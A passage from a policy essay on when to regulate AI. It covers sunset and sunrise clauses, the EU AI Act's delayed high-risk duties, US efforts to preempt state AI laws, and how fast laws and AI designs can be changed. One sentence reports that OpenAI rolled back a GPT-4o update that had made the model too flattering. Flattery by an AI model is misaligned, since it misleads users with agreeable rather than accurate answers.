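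Useful laws can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It had support in both parties but expired in September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress did not revive it until November, and then only temporarily. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035.

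Texas has used sunsets more systematically. Since 1977 most of its agencies have been set to expire, usually every 12 years, and a commission with its own staff reviews each agency beforehand. The state has abolished dozens of agencies this way. But in 2017 legislators failed to extend the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because of an unrelated quarrel, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. These examples suggest that an expiry date leads to a serious review only if it is somebody's job to conduct one, and that a sunset is risky for a law that people rely on every day. They don't show how often sunset clauses work.

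The Commission wanted a sunrise clause for the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, with backstop dates in case that took too long. The final law dropped the confirmation requirement and made the backstop dates the fixed start dates.

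Replacing the trigger with a fixed date probably sacrificed little. Under the trigger, the duties for uses such as hiring would have started earlier only if the Commission had confirmed the standards before June 2027, and CEN and CENELEC, the bodies writing them, had already missed two deadlines. The fixed date let companies plan. It also removed an incentive to stall, since industry employees fill many of the seats on standards committees and could have delayed their employers' legal duties by working slowly.

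The waiting rule is a kind of sunrise clause triggered by the arrival of a dominant design, but it has no date by which regulation must start. A legislature persuaded by the rule could enact a safety duty now that takes effect when an agency finds that a design has become dominant, or on a fixed date if the agency hasn't done so by then. That would at least prevent indefinite waiting, although the agency would still have trouble recognizing when a design has become dominant.

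Mandatory review is the mildest option and often the least effective. Europe kept its GSM radio band reserved until 2009, even though a report on it was due in 1996. California's annual recommendations could similarly fail to produce timely changes. A review is more effective if officials can change the rule themselves, as the European Commission can with its compute threshold. That power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

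### Preemption in the United States

In the United States, the biggest dispute over early rules is about who may write them. Congress can preempt, or override, state laws in areas where it has the power to legislate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the proposal's main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

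Supporters of preempting state enforcement of AI laws soon tried again. In November 2025, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to add preemption to, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The next month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't override a state law by itself.

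The 2026 proposals offered more in exchange for preempting state laws. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a House draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but give companies a federal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

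*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of AI bills in Congress. None of the proposals to preempt state AI laws had been enacted by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

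If Congress passes no rule of its own, a moratorium on state laws is itself a policy, and it is as hard to undo as any other federal statute. People often describe it instead as a way to keep options open until Congress knows more. But states couldn't respond to a new danger until both chambers and the president agreed to let them, and 41 senators can usually block a bill. Congress would also lose the chance to see how different state rules work. A broadly worded moratorium could even weaken the alternative that Dickinson and Frazier prefer, because most negligence and product liability law is state law.

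Opponents of state AI laws reasonably reply that California's rules can bind developers everywhere, so leaving states free to regulate lets one legislature set national policy. They add that a company may face 50 different versions of the same duty. These objections support a single federal rule more strongly than they support having no rule.

A time limit helps because the states would regain their powers without a vote, but Congress can extend it. In 1998, Congress barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years, the same period as in the House draft. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. That may have been good tax policy, but the original time limit did little to keep the ban open to revision.

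### Changing a law and changing a design

Early rules are therefore hard to undo only for some rules and some legislatures. The EU took about 15 months to postpone its high-risk duties, counting from the first missed deadline for standards in April 2025. Congress took about a year to get rid of the device that stopped cars from starting until people buckled up, but the Audio Home Recording Act is still in force after 34 years.

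The earlier inequality between the expected losses from acting and waiting can show how much the speed of revision matters. In that example, an early rule had a 50% chance of being wrong, and waiting had an expected loss of 5 at a 20% risk of lock-in. Suppose a bad rule causes a loss of 5 for each year it stays in force. If legislators need four years to correct it, the total loss is 20 and the expected loss from acting early is 10, so waiting is better. If they need only 15 months, the total is 6.25 and the expected loss is about 3.1, so acting early is better. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two governments could face the same technology, know equally little about it, and sensibly choose different dates to regulate.

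AI designs vary at least as much as rules do in how easily they can be changed. OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering within days, faster than any legislature could have acted, and a statute that prescribes a particular fix may remain in force after such a problem is gone. Authorization for AI agents' use of tools will probably take years to improve, longer than the EU needed to amend its AI Act. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

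Legislators can also write a law so that it is easier to change later, for example by letting an agency update the numbers in it or by covering fewer companies. Developers can make some designs easier to change too, for example by keeping an older version of a model ready to restore.
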